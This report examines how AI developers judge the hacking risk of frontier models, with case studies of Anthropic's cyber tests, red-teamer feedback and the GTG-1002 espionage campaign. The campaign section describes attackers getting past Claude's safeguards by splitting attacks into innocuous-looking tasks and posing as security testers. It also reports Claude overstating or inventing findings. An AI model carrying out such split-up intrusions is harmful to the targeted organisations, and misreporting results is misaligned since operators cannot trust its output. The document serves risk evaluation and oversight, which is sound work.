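# Expert red-teamer judgement as the deciding evidence in frontier AI cyber risk verdicts

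## How a cyber risk verdict is reached and where expert judgement enters

A cyber risk verdict is an AI developer's published conclusion on whether a model's hacking ability reaches a level that calls for stronger safeguards. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, issue these verdicts when they release a new model, usually in a long technical report called a system card. The verdict can affect who may use the model, how closely the developer monitors that use, and in some cases whether development continues.

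The evidence comes partly from scored tests and partly from red teamers, security experts who try to use the model for attack tasks under controlled conditions and report what it can and cannot do. Some work for the developer and others under contract. Expert judgement is a conclusion that a red teamer draws from experience with the model, rather than by applying a fixed rule to a score. It became more important in 2025 and 2026, as models began to pass most of the scored tests. It can lead to a higher or lower risk verdict.

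### Threat models and thresholds

An assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack what, through which steps, and at which steps an AI model would make a difference. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by the large AI developers, analysts look above all for bottlenecks, the steps that now stop most would-be attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains two threat models. In the first, unskilled groups use AI against poorly protected targets, or elite groups use it to run many operations in parallel. In the second, AI systems carry out very advanced operations on their own and let a state with few resources operate like an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for the most capable hacking groups.

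A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires it to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish or by automating the work of finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model with tools reaches Critical if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" against hardened targets, given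 only a high-level goal.

At High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At Critical, the duty begins during development, and the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The two levels remained in use that autumn. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November, one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

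Neither definition contains a number, so somebody has to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant", and how many systems make "many". OpenAI's paraphrase in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lowers the bar a little. There, a High model is one that can build working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or one that can "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions, and assisting a human intruder is a lower bar than automating the intrusion. The Forum found similarly loose thresholds across the industry. Several companies tie theirs to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift (how much more a person can do with the model than without it), and the Forum concedes that each developer must judge for itself how much that is.

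Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, sets thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research, but Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it defines none for cyber at any safety level. (The Forum's table of its members' thresholds, current to January 2026, does, however, include a cyber entry for Anthropic: the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks".) Without a formal threshold, a cyber verdict at Anthropic was a conclusion about how capable the model was and which safeguards it needed.

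### What the tests measure

Most of the scored tests derive from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions. The tester sets up a vulnerable program, website or cipher, hides a piece of text (the flag) behind the weakness, and gives the model a command line and the usual hacking tools. The model solves the challenge if it returns the flag, so scoring requires no judgement. In a cyber range, which is more elaborate, the tester simulates a computer network and the model attempts a full multi-step attack. It has to scout the network, break into one machine, gain higher privileges there, and move on to the next.

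Both formats are easier than a real intrusion. In a CTF challenge, the model is told that there is a flag to find, whereas a real intruder works with much vaguer information. The model's training data may also include published solutions. The Forum notes that ranges may contain no defenders.

Models do not succeed every time, so testers let them try repeatedly and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt at a task has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

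pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@30, the chance of at least one success in thirty attempts, of about 96%. Anthropic uses pass@30 as the standard for its cyber tests. The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. An attacker who can check each result and retry freely benefits from all thirty attempts, but an intruder who sets off an alarm on the second does not. Anthropic makes a related point that novices may gain little from a model that succeeds only occasionally, because they need it to do the whole job unaided.

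A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or rules anything out. This can happen quickly. OpenAI's models went from 27% on CTF challenges in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 76% in November (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's current cyber tests. Irregular, a security company whose tests both developers use, wrote in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that some recent models had mostly saturated even the single-task tests rated "hard". It argued that operations are difficult because they require chaining many tasks together, which single-task tests don't measure. Irregular was promoting a replacement at the time, a suite of attack scenarios that no model had yet solved, but the developers' own results also suggest that existing tests are becoming saturated.

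### Why a pass settles less than a failure

In "pwn" challenges, the model must exploit insecure software on a remote server. Anthropic reasons that a model without this skill is unlikely to run an attack by itself or to be of real use to an expert, so failure is good evidence that the dangerous capability is absent. It calls consistent success only "likely a minimum requirement" for that capability, because real systems run more complex software, change quickly and resist repeated attempts.

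Put as logic, the capability implies a pass. It follows that a failure implies no capability, and nothing follows from a pass. Put as probability, the worth of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio

P(pass | dangerous) / P(pass | not dangerous)

Once nearly every new model passes a test, the probability of passing is close to 1 whether or not a model is dangerous, and the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1. An assessor therefore learns little from another pass about whether the model is dangerous.

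Ruling out a capability can also go wrong, because a model may fail a test when the testers did a poor job of elicitation, the effort to bring out its full ability. They may have given it bad tools, or left in place the safety training that makes it refuse. OpenAI therefore treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Treating a failed test as a rule-out requires a confident judgement that the testers tried hard enough.

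After a model passes a test, developers still have to judge whether its skills meet the risk threshold. They ask experts whether skill at CTF challenges carries over to a company network with staff watching it, or whether the model would save a competent criminal a week or an hour, because the saturated tests cannot settle these questions. For its Codex models, OpenAI likewise treated high scores on three tests as necessary but not sufficient. The Forum says more generally that a single evaluation will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, that developers should weigh several kinds of evidence together, and that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

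### Who decides

According to Anthropic's documentation, three in-house teams, one of them for cyber, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and summarised their findings in a capabilities report. A separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised the report. Anthropic gathered evidence throughout from automated tests, uplift trials, outside red teamers and other third parties, and consulted external experts on the final results. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received the report and the criticism, then set the model's AI Safety Level, the tier of protections under which Anthropic releases it. Anthropic's policy tied no level to hacking ability, so they had no rule for how the cyber findings should affect this decision. Anthropic responded to the findings by adding safeguards against cyber misuse.

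OpenAI's process begins with automated tests that it calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical capability level. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. Company leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The group can find that the model has reached High or Critical, or, if the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, that it has not. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which may include red teaming by human experts, expert consultations and studies by outside evaluators. The group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and may do so without the group. The board of directors may reverse it.

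A score above an indicative threshold therefore prompts OpenAI to consider a finding but does not decide it, because under its framework the finding also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The red-teamers do not make the final decision at either company. Their opinion reaches the decision-makers in a report that someone else may have written.

### Four places for expert judgement

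Expert judgement enters this process when experts design the tasks, rate their difficulty, and probe the model by hand, and when somebody weighs all the evidence. The design and rating happen before the model's first attempt and affect every score.

Anthropic and expert partners designed its challenges with the aim of making them harder than public ones and closer to real attacks. Scores on these challenges cannot reveal an ability that the designers did not think to test, or tested with too few tasks. For signs of catastrophic risk, Anthropic relies most on network challenges, in which the model must work its way across several machines. Four of its 58 challenges, which span five categories, are network challenges, and Anthropic rates one of them easy and three medium. It rates 29 of the 58 easy, 15 medium and 14 hard.

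Those ratings come from SOLVE, a difficulty score from 0 to 10 developed by the company Irregular. *Introducing SOLVE* describes it as a framework for making a judgement, "not an objective score". An expert who knows the challenge and its solution answers questions about four things: how hard the code is to analyse, how hard the flaw is to discover, how hard a working exploit is to develop, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. A formula turns the answers into four component scores and combines these by a "smooth maximum", so that the total lies close to the highest component. A challenge with components of 2, 2, 8 and 1 would score near 8, whereas an average would give 3.25. Scores up to 3.9 count as easy, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as hard and 9.0 upwards as expert. Because the total depends so heavily on the highest component, a single answer can change a challenge's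 category. If one rater puts that component at 6.5 and another puts it at 7.5, the first may rate the challenge medium and the second hard.

Irregular checked SOLVE scores against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition with 2,073 registered teams. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge (on a logarithmic scale), 79% of the variation in the challenge writers' stated difficulty, and 72% of the variation in the time to the first solution (also on a logarithmic scale). For comparison, the number of solvers and the time to first solution accounted for 88% of each other's variation. SOLVE's results are respectable for a method that needs no competition, but the sample was small and all the solvers were human. Irregular warns that experts may score the same task differently, and that what is difficult for people and what is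 difficult for models may come to differ.

The published version, 0.5, also has gaps in the areas that matter most to the verdicts. It does not cover network simulations or reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), so if Anthropic used that version, 12 of its 58 ratings fall outside the stated scope. Raters also cannot score a challenge that requires a zero-day they don't know about, because judging how hard a flaw is to find requires knowing the flaw. Finding such flaws is a large part of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

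A statement such as "the model solved eight of ten hard challenges" thus already reflects expert opinion about what to ask and what is hard. A red teamer probing by hand can also change targets halfway, give a hint where the model stalls, or pursue an odd result that no test-writer anticipated. The Forum values the method for this adaptability. But red teamers have no standard set of tasks, so two of them may look at different things and come away with different impressions. The people in the decision chains must then judge what the scores, red-team reports and outside assessments amount to together.

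### The question for each case

Expert judgement enters at every stage, so it plays some part in every verdict. It was the deciding evidence if the developer would have reached a different verdict had the scores been the same but the experts reported the opposite. If V(s, e) is the verdict that a developer reaches on scores s and expert opinion e, the opinion was deciding when V(s, e) differs from V(s, not-e).

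The only judgement to reverse is e, the opinion of the people who worked with the model or whom the developer consulted about it. Task design and difficulty ratings also involve judgement, but they are built into the scores and so stay fixed. Weighing is the function V itself, so reversing it would change every verdict by definition.

Each case falls into one of three categories. Expert opinion decided the verdict if the scores were inconclusive or pointed the other way and the developer gives the opinion as its reason. It agreed with the scores if the verdict would have been the same without it. An OpenAI model that stays well under every indicative threshold comes close to this second category, although the framework says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" then conclude that the model is below High, and an alarmed red teamer could still prompt a deep dive. In the remaining cases,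 the published record does not show whether expert opinion decided the verdict.

The burden of proof also changes how much an expert's opinion affects the verdict. If a developer asks whether it can rule a capability out, one expert's credible doubt may be enough to raise the verdict. The same doubt can make no difference if the developer asks whether the model has reached the threshold, because experts who want a higher verdict must then show that it has.

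In its first notice about its model Astra, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that internal test results "in addition to expert assessments" had led it to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The notice doesn't give scores, describe what the experts thought, or indicate which evidence weighed more, so readers can't tell whether expert judgement decided the verdict. If the experts had disagreed, OpenAI might have kept Astra at High, or it might have issued the same warning on the test results alone.

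## Claude Sonnet 4.5: red-teamer feedback and the espionage campaign disclosed weeks later

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. In the system card, it concluded that the model could not yet "substantially increase the number or scale of cyber-enabled catastrophic events", citing test scores and a brief summary of red teamers' opinions. On 13 November the company disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to break into real organisations, with the AI doing most of the hands-on work. Because the hackers had used an earlier model, some readers of the two documents concluded that the red teamers had been wrong about Sonnet 4.5.

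### The tests

Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for this model either, and instead tracked abilities relevant to three threat models. In the first, groups with few resources and little skill carry out attacks with grave consequences, which would require AI to automate most steps of an attack. In the second, smaller attacks, such as ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, become much more common. In the third, AI helps the most sophisticated groups, including states. Anthropic noted that AI might need to supply only a small part of these groups' attacks to make a difference.

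Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on public tests. Given 30 attempts at each challenge, it solved more than 80% of the 37 that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of CTF challenges taken from past competitions. With ten attempts it solved 76.5%, against 35.9% for a model Anthropic had released in February, according to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025). On CyberGym, where the task is to reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, it succeeded on 28.9% of tasks with a budget of $2 per task, and on 66.7% with 30 attempts, at about $45 per task.

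Passes like these rule little out, so the verdict depended on harder tests. Anthropic used 23 private challenges it had built with Irregular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessors mainly at the Medium and Hard levels, and scored near zero at Expert level. Those scores are averages over single attempts, and a model with a 2% chance per attempt would still have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic warned in the card that repeated trials, better software around the model and looser limits on its output might reveal abilities that existing tests did not capture.

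The most realistic tests were the Incalmo cyber ranges, which Anthropic developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Each range has 25 to 50 machines, and the model's goal is to extract critical data. Anthropic gave each model five trials per range and recorded whether it obtained any of the data, how much it obtained, and in how many trials it succeeded. On the four ranges where at least one model obtained any critical data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 equalled or beat earlier models on almost every measure. It also breached a type of network that no earlier model had breached, which has 30 machines, including 15 web servers running a vulnerable version of the Apache Struts software. No model obtained any critical data on the other five ranges.

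Anthropic later described a successful run on one range, a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The model scanned the target in about two minutes, recognised the Struts software, and recalled the flaw that the real intruders had used. It wrote a working exploit, found login keys on the web server, and used them to copy files from databases that it could not reach directly. It used an ordinary command line and standard hacking tools. However, it succeeded in only two of five trials, the flaw was well documented, and nobody was defending the network.

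Anthropic was reassured mainly by the five ranges that no model breached. It wrote that this failure pointed to a "critical gap" in the model's ability to run "mostly-autonomous" operations from start to finish. Five trials per range is little evidence for that conclusion, and Anthropic's test setup weakens it further.

The ranges take their name from a toolkit, Incalmo, which turns a model's plan of attack into the exact commands needed to carry it out. In an earlier experiment with six older models, Anthropic and the Carnegie Mellon researchers found that models using the toolkit fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, they failed almost completely. Anthropic left the toolkit out when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the grounds that models had become more capable. That made success more impressive, but it also made failure less reassuring, because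 weaker models had already breached most of these networks once somebody had built them the right tool. (The researchers had built some of the toolkit with these scenarios in mind, so an attacker would have to extend it for real networks.)

### What the red teamers reported

The card's cyber conclusions mention the red teamers in half a sentence. After noting that the model still failed the most difficult challenges, Anthropic added that "qualitative feedback from red teamers" suggested the model could not carry out "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations".

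Anthropic does not say who the red teamers were, how many there were, or whether they worked for the company. It also does not say how long they spent with the model, which targets they attacked, or whether they gave it any tools beyond those in the scored tests. Readers cannot tell whether they all agreed, or what they took "mostly-autonomous" and "advanced" to mean.

Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic reported another exercise in expert judgement much more fully. To find out whether the model could automate AI research, it asked seven of its own researchers to spend more than two hours each trying the model on their own work. They took notes, kept transcripts and estimated how much faster the model made them. Anthropic had decided beforehand to consider the ability ruled out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher and their median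 estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of the seven thought it could replace one, and the six who gave numbers estimated gains from 15% to about 100%, with a median of 25%. Seven employees are a small and hardly disinterested panel, but the card reports what Anthropic asked them, how they answered and which answers would have led to a different conclusion, and it reports none of this for the cyber feedback.

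Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* combines repeated runs of the company's challenges with a "qualitative assessment" of how the model succeeded and failed. In some cases the model listed several possible solutions, some of them correct, but never tried any, either because it doubted they would work or because it had too many options. Irregular concluded that the model would give "only limited help to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". It based this conclusion partly on the model's inability to solve most of the hard challenges, so its opinion is not independent of the scores. Irregular's staff may be among the red teamers Anthropic had in mind, though neither company says so.

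The red-teamers' feedback was anonymous, but Anthropic's post on cyber defenders gave the names and employers of two experts it quoted on the model's value for defence. One, the chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, said Claude showed "strong promise for red teaming" because it came up with creative attack scenarios. This is consistent with the anonymous feedback, since a model can suggest good attacks without being able to run them.

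### Agreement with the scores

The red teamers' feedback agreed with the test scores and did not override them. Whatever the red teamers reported, Anthropic would still have had near-zero results on the Expert challenges and five ranges that no model could breach. It had already inferred from the ranges alone that the model could not run "mostly-autonomous" operations, and it then used the same term for the red teamers' view. It introduced the overall verdict with the words "Based on our evaluation results".

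A red teamer might still have changed the verdict by producing a log of the model breaking into a realistic network unaided, which would have outweighed any number of tests the model had failed. A red teamer who disagreed with the verdict but had no such log would more likely have prompted further testing.

The safeguards might have stayed the same whatever the red teamers concluded. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 because it outperformed Claude Opus 4.1, which already had those protections, and because the company could not clearly rule out the risks they address. It based this decision on its automated evaluations. A finding that the model was "notably more capable" than its predecessors would have required a comprehensive assessment, but Anthropic had judged that it was not. No level in the company's policy depended on hacking ability, so the red teamers' opinion on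 it had no fixed consequence.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's own investigators are the main source on the espionage campaign. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they detected it in mid-September 2025 and named the group behind it GTG-1002. Over the next ten days they worked out its extent, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. Anthropic does not say which version of Claude the group used, but it detected the campaign about two weeks before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the group must have been using an earlier model. Anthropic must also have known about the campaign when it published the system card, although the card's cyber conclusions do not mention it.

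The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. It built a software framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and connected it to hacking programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. The framework split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

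An operator entered a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code and checked that it would work, then reported its findings. A human reviewed the report and decided whether to go ahead. Claude then broke in, collected passwords and certificates, and tried them on other machines, but needed human approval for especially sensitive systems. At one technology company it queried databases, extracted data and sorted the results by their value to an intelligence service, and humans made the final decision on what to steal.

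Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of the requests that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", and that humans had contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Its shorter web summary applied the 80 to 90% figure to the whole campaign and estimated that humans had made four to six critical decisions per campaign. A day after publishing the summary, Anthropic corrected the AI's request count from thousands per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

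The percentage depends on what one counts. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human worked for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours to extract a database, and the human worked for five to twenty minutes. The human share of working time is at most about 14% in either example, and usually much less. These figures exclude the time the group spent building the framework. Counting that time would raise the human share, and weighting tasks by importance would raise it further, because the operators chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps.

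The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools that professional security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic found that the group's custom work had gone into connecting these tools rather than inventing new ones. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

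### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers did not believe the account or thought it contained too little information to judge. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check their systems for an intruder. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared them privately with partners. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks the AI had accelerated, how often humans had stepped in, or how reliable its output had been.

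Others questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the researcher Daniel Card calling the affair "a marketing stunt". The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, had a more substantial objection. He refused to believe that attackers could get these models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Like the red teamers' feedback, his argument is based on hands-on experience and supports the same conclusion. If skilled testers cannot get a model to work through an attack reliably, he has reason to doubt that criminals or spies can. However, GTG-1002 may have put far more work into its framework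 than a tester would during a few sessions with the model.

If the sceptics are right, the campaign gives little reason to think that the red teamers were wrong. It counts against them only if the AI did most of the work, and the only evidence for that comes from Anthropic. The company's logs would show how many requests Claude handled and how quickly, but they would be a poorer guide to what the operators did on their own machines. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude.

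### Did the campaign refute the red teamers?

If Anthropic's account is accurate, there is a simple argument against the red teamers' judgement. An AI that performs 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an intrusion is running a mostly autonomous operation, in the ordinary sense of "mostly". The AI used in the campaign was an earlier model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which matched or beat its predecessors on almost every cyber test. If the earlier model could run such an operation in mid-September, Sonnet 4.5 could presumably do so at the end of the month, although the red teamers had suggested that it could not.

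Defenders of the feedback can reply that humans directed the campaign. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework, and that people had built it. He also said that Claude did not move from scanning to attacking until a human had reviewed the results, which was why Anthropic called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found a similar division of labour in a later campaign that used DeepSeek. The AI picked targets and started attacks without human intervention, but the intrusions with confirmed effects were carried out manually.

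This reply holds if the red teamers were judging what the model could do alone, with no purpose-built framework and nobody to correct its mistakes. Anthropic had tested it under much the same conditions on the ranges. But an attacker can build a framework, and experiments with the Incalmo toolkit had already shown how much difference one could make. On this reading, the feedback was accurate but was little reassurance about what a well-resourced group could do with the model.

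The simplicity of the techniques is a weaker defence. It supports the claim that the model could not run advanced operations, but the red teamers had reportedly also ruled out mostly autonomous operations, and simple attacks can be autonomous. Simple attacks can also do harm. Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, argued in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (2025) that the innovation lay in the framework, and that open-source tools were to be expected in what looked to him like a research project. He thought the method would suit groups that attack many targets and can tolerate some failures. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* likewise describes the tools as relatively unsophisticated and the speed as new. Anthropic's threat models included a large increase in lower-consequence attacks, for which speed and volume matter more than sophistication.

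The dispute also depends on what "mostly autonomous" means, which Anthropic never defined. GTG-1002 qualifies if the AI only has to carry out most of the steps, but not if it has to move from one phase of an attack to the next without asking anyone. Anthropic wrote that the attack had gone ahead "without substantial human intervention", while the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "partially autonomous". Klein stressed the human role to CyberScoop but told VentureBeat that Claude had been doing "the work of nearly an entire red team". According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), experts had been predicting fully autonomous attacks within 12 to 18 months, and the campaign had shortened that timeline, though by Anthropic's account the campaign itself was not fully autonomous.

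The campaign casts less doubt on Anthropic's overall verdict than on the red-teamers' feedback. The verdict concerned catastrophic events, and a handful of successful break-ins for espionage, though serious for the victims, are not a catastrophe and don't show that the model could cause one.

The threat model about sophisticated groups is the harder case, because GTG-1002 was such a group. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. If he is right, Claude gave a state-sponsored group considerable uplift while humans kept control of the important decisions. None of the risk tests in the system card measured this kind of uplift. The CTF challenges and cyber ranges tested what the model could do by itself, and Anthropic reported no trial that compared skilled operators with and without it. Irregular did judge how much the model would help a person, but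 it considered a moderately skilled operator, and the people who built the GTG-1002 framework were probably more skilled.

The red teamers probably judged the model alone, as Anthropic's other tests suggest, rather than the model inside a framework like the one used in the campaign. If so, their reported view is compatible with the campaign, but they answered the wrong question. If they had a comparable framework and still found that the model needed a human for most of the work, they were wrong. Anthropic could have settled the matter by reporting what tools the red teamers had given the model and how often they had to step in during an attempted attack. Readers could then have compared the number of interventions with the four to six human decisions in each GTG-1002 intrusion.

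## Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview: judgement after the tests were saturated

When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it could cite cyber ranges that no model had breached. It had fewer such failures to cite for its next models. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was the first Claude model to solve one of the company's network challenges unassisted. It succeeded on 82% of single attempts at Cybench challenges, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic considered the increase "within expectation" and wrote that it believed the model had no "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It did not say what result would have led it to believe otherwise.

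Such a result would have amounted to a threshold, and Anthropic explained in the same card why it had not set one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy counted an incident as catastrophic if it caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. No past cyberattack had reached that scale, and Anthropic made no commitments because it was too unsure that one ever would. But a developer that is unsure of the consequences can still name the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels. Anthropic's argument also depends on how it defines a catastrophe. For regulatory purposes it uses a much lower bar, which covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

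### Scores near the ceiling

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic again allowed thirty attempts at each of its challenges.

| Category | Solved | Number in the card's description |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 13 of 13 | 15 |
| Cryptography | 16 of 18 | 22 |
| Binary exploitation ("pwn") | 5 of 7 | 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 6 of 6 | 8 |
| Networks | 5 of 5 | 4 |

The model solved 45 of 49 challenges. The descriptions of these categories list 58, and Anthropic does not explain the difference, so readers cannot tell whether the missing challenges were hard. The network results covered six challenges in the November card and five in the February card, although the descriptions in both list four. Anthropic may have counted some variants separately.

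Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93% of single attempts at Cybench challenges, and with thirty attempts it solved all 37 challenges that Anthropic ran. The 93% probably understated its ability, because Anthropic had found by April that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the April results, gives the revised single-attempt score as 100%. Anthropic ran only 35 challenges by then, which may explain part of the change.

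Anthropic's February claim that all its cyber tests were saturated holds for Cybench but is too strong for the rest. Opus 4.6 reproduced 66% of the known flaws in CyberGym on the first attempt, and another Claude model reached 83% within two months, so there was still room for improvement on that test. Opus 4.6 also failed to solve two of the seven binary exploitation challenges in thirty attempts at each, and Anthropic regards failure in that category as good evidence that a model is not dangerous. The company based its verdict on what people had found by using the model, not on those failures.

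### What hands-on testing added

Anthropic's own testers found Opus 4.6 "noticeably more capable" than Opus 4.5 in a variety of red-teaming tasks. They saw signs of abilities that no earlier model had shown and that the company had expected to appear later. The model also failed many of the hardest tasks.

As with Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic does not say how many people did this work, which tasks they used or which abilities surprised them. Its one example is that the model was more useful for finding vulnerabilities at scale, and it refers readers to a separate post for details. The remark about timing is especially hard to interpret because the card compares the model with a forecast it does not state. An ability can appear earlier than expected because the model is strong or because the forecast was too cautious.

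The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had access to Opus 4.6 for one week. CAISI and other government partners had the model attempt hundreds of cyber challenges on its own. They also had security experts use it on real-world tasks, in sessions that sometimes lasted several days. The testers found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source and closed-source software, which CAISI planned to report to the maintainers.

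These discoveries are better evidence of skill than a solved CTF challenge, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. However, Anthropic's summary does not specify whether the model found them alone or experts found them with its help. It also gives neither the share of challenges solved nor a comparison with experts working unaided, so it does not show how much the model helped the experts. The card also omits any conclusion CAISI reached about the risk.

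### What the judgement could decide

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3, the same level as Opus 4.5. The cyber findings affected the protections against misuse but not the safety level. Anthropic introduced new probes to detect misuse more quickly and said it might block malicious traffic in real time, which would hinder some legitimate security research.

Anthropic said it based its assessment on test scores, internal testing and threat intelligence together. If its testers had reported no improvement over Opus 4.5, the scores would still have risen, and the company would have known from the GTG-1002 campaign that state-backed hackers were using its models. It might well have added the same protections. The published record does not show how much the testers influenced the decision compared with the other evidence.

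The testers' influence on the upper limit is clearer. Apart from four unsolved challenges and the third of CyberGym that the model did not solve, the card's only evidence that Opus 4.6 was not even more dangerous was the report that it had failed the hardest red-teaming tasks. If the testers had reported that it succeeded, the scores would have given Anthropic little reason to doubt them.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research, where the model had passed most of the tests meant to rule the ability out. It relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher. The company expected to need more such expert judgement in future. It also prepared the risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, so that its compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective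 assessments". This is a sensible way to handle weak evidence, because a wrong impression then does less damage. Anthropic could not do the same for hacking, because it had not defined a higher standard to meet. It could only choose protections case by case, and without a stated threshold nobody could show that it had chosen too few.

### Mythos Preview and the restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity.

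Anthropic stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Under a new version of the policy, the company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Its summary of those risks covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. The model was the first that Anthropic described in a system card without making it generally available, although the company's formal process had found it acceptable.

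Cybench could not distinguish the model Anthropic released generally from the one it withheld. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges on each of ten attempts, and Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score after the correction. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, but that test only measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and Anthropic was more worried about what a model could do with a flaw once it had one.

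*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a small team of Anthropic researchers spent several weeks using the model on real software. They put each program in an isolated container with its source code and asked the model to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they had the model rank the program's files by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug, then assigned different files to separate copies of the model. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test for suspected bugs, and wrote a report if it found something. Another copy then filtered out reports of trivial problems.

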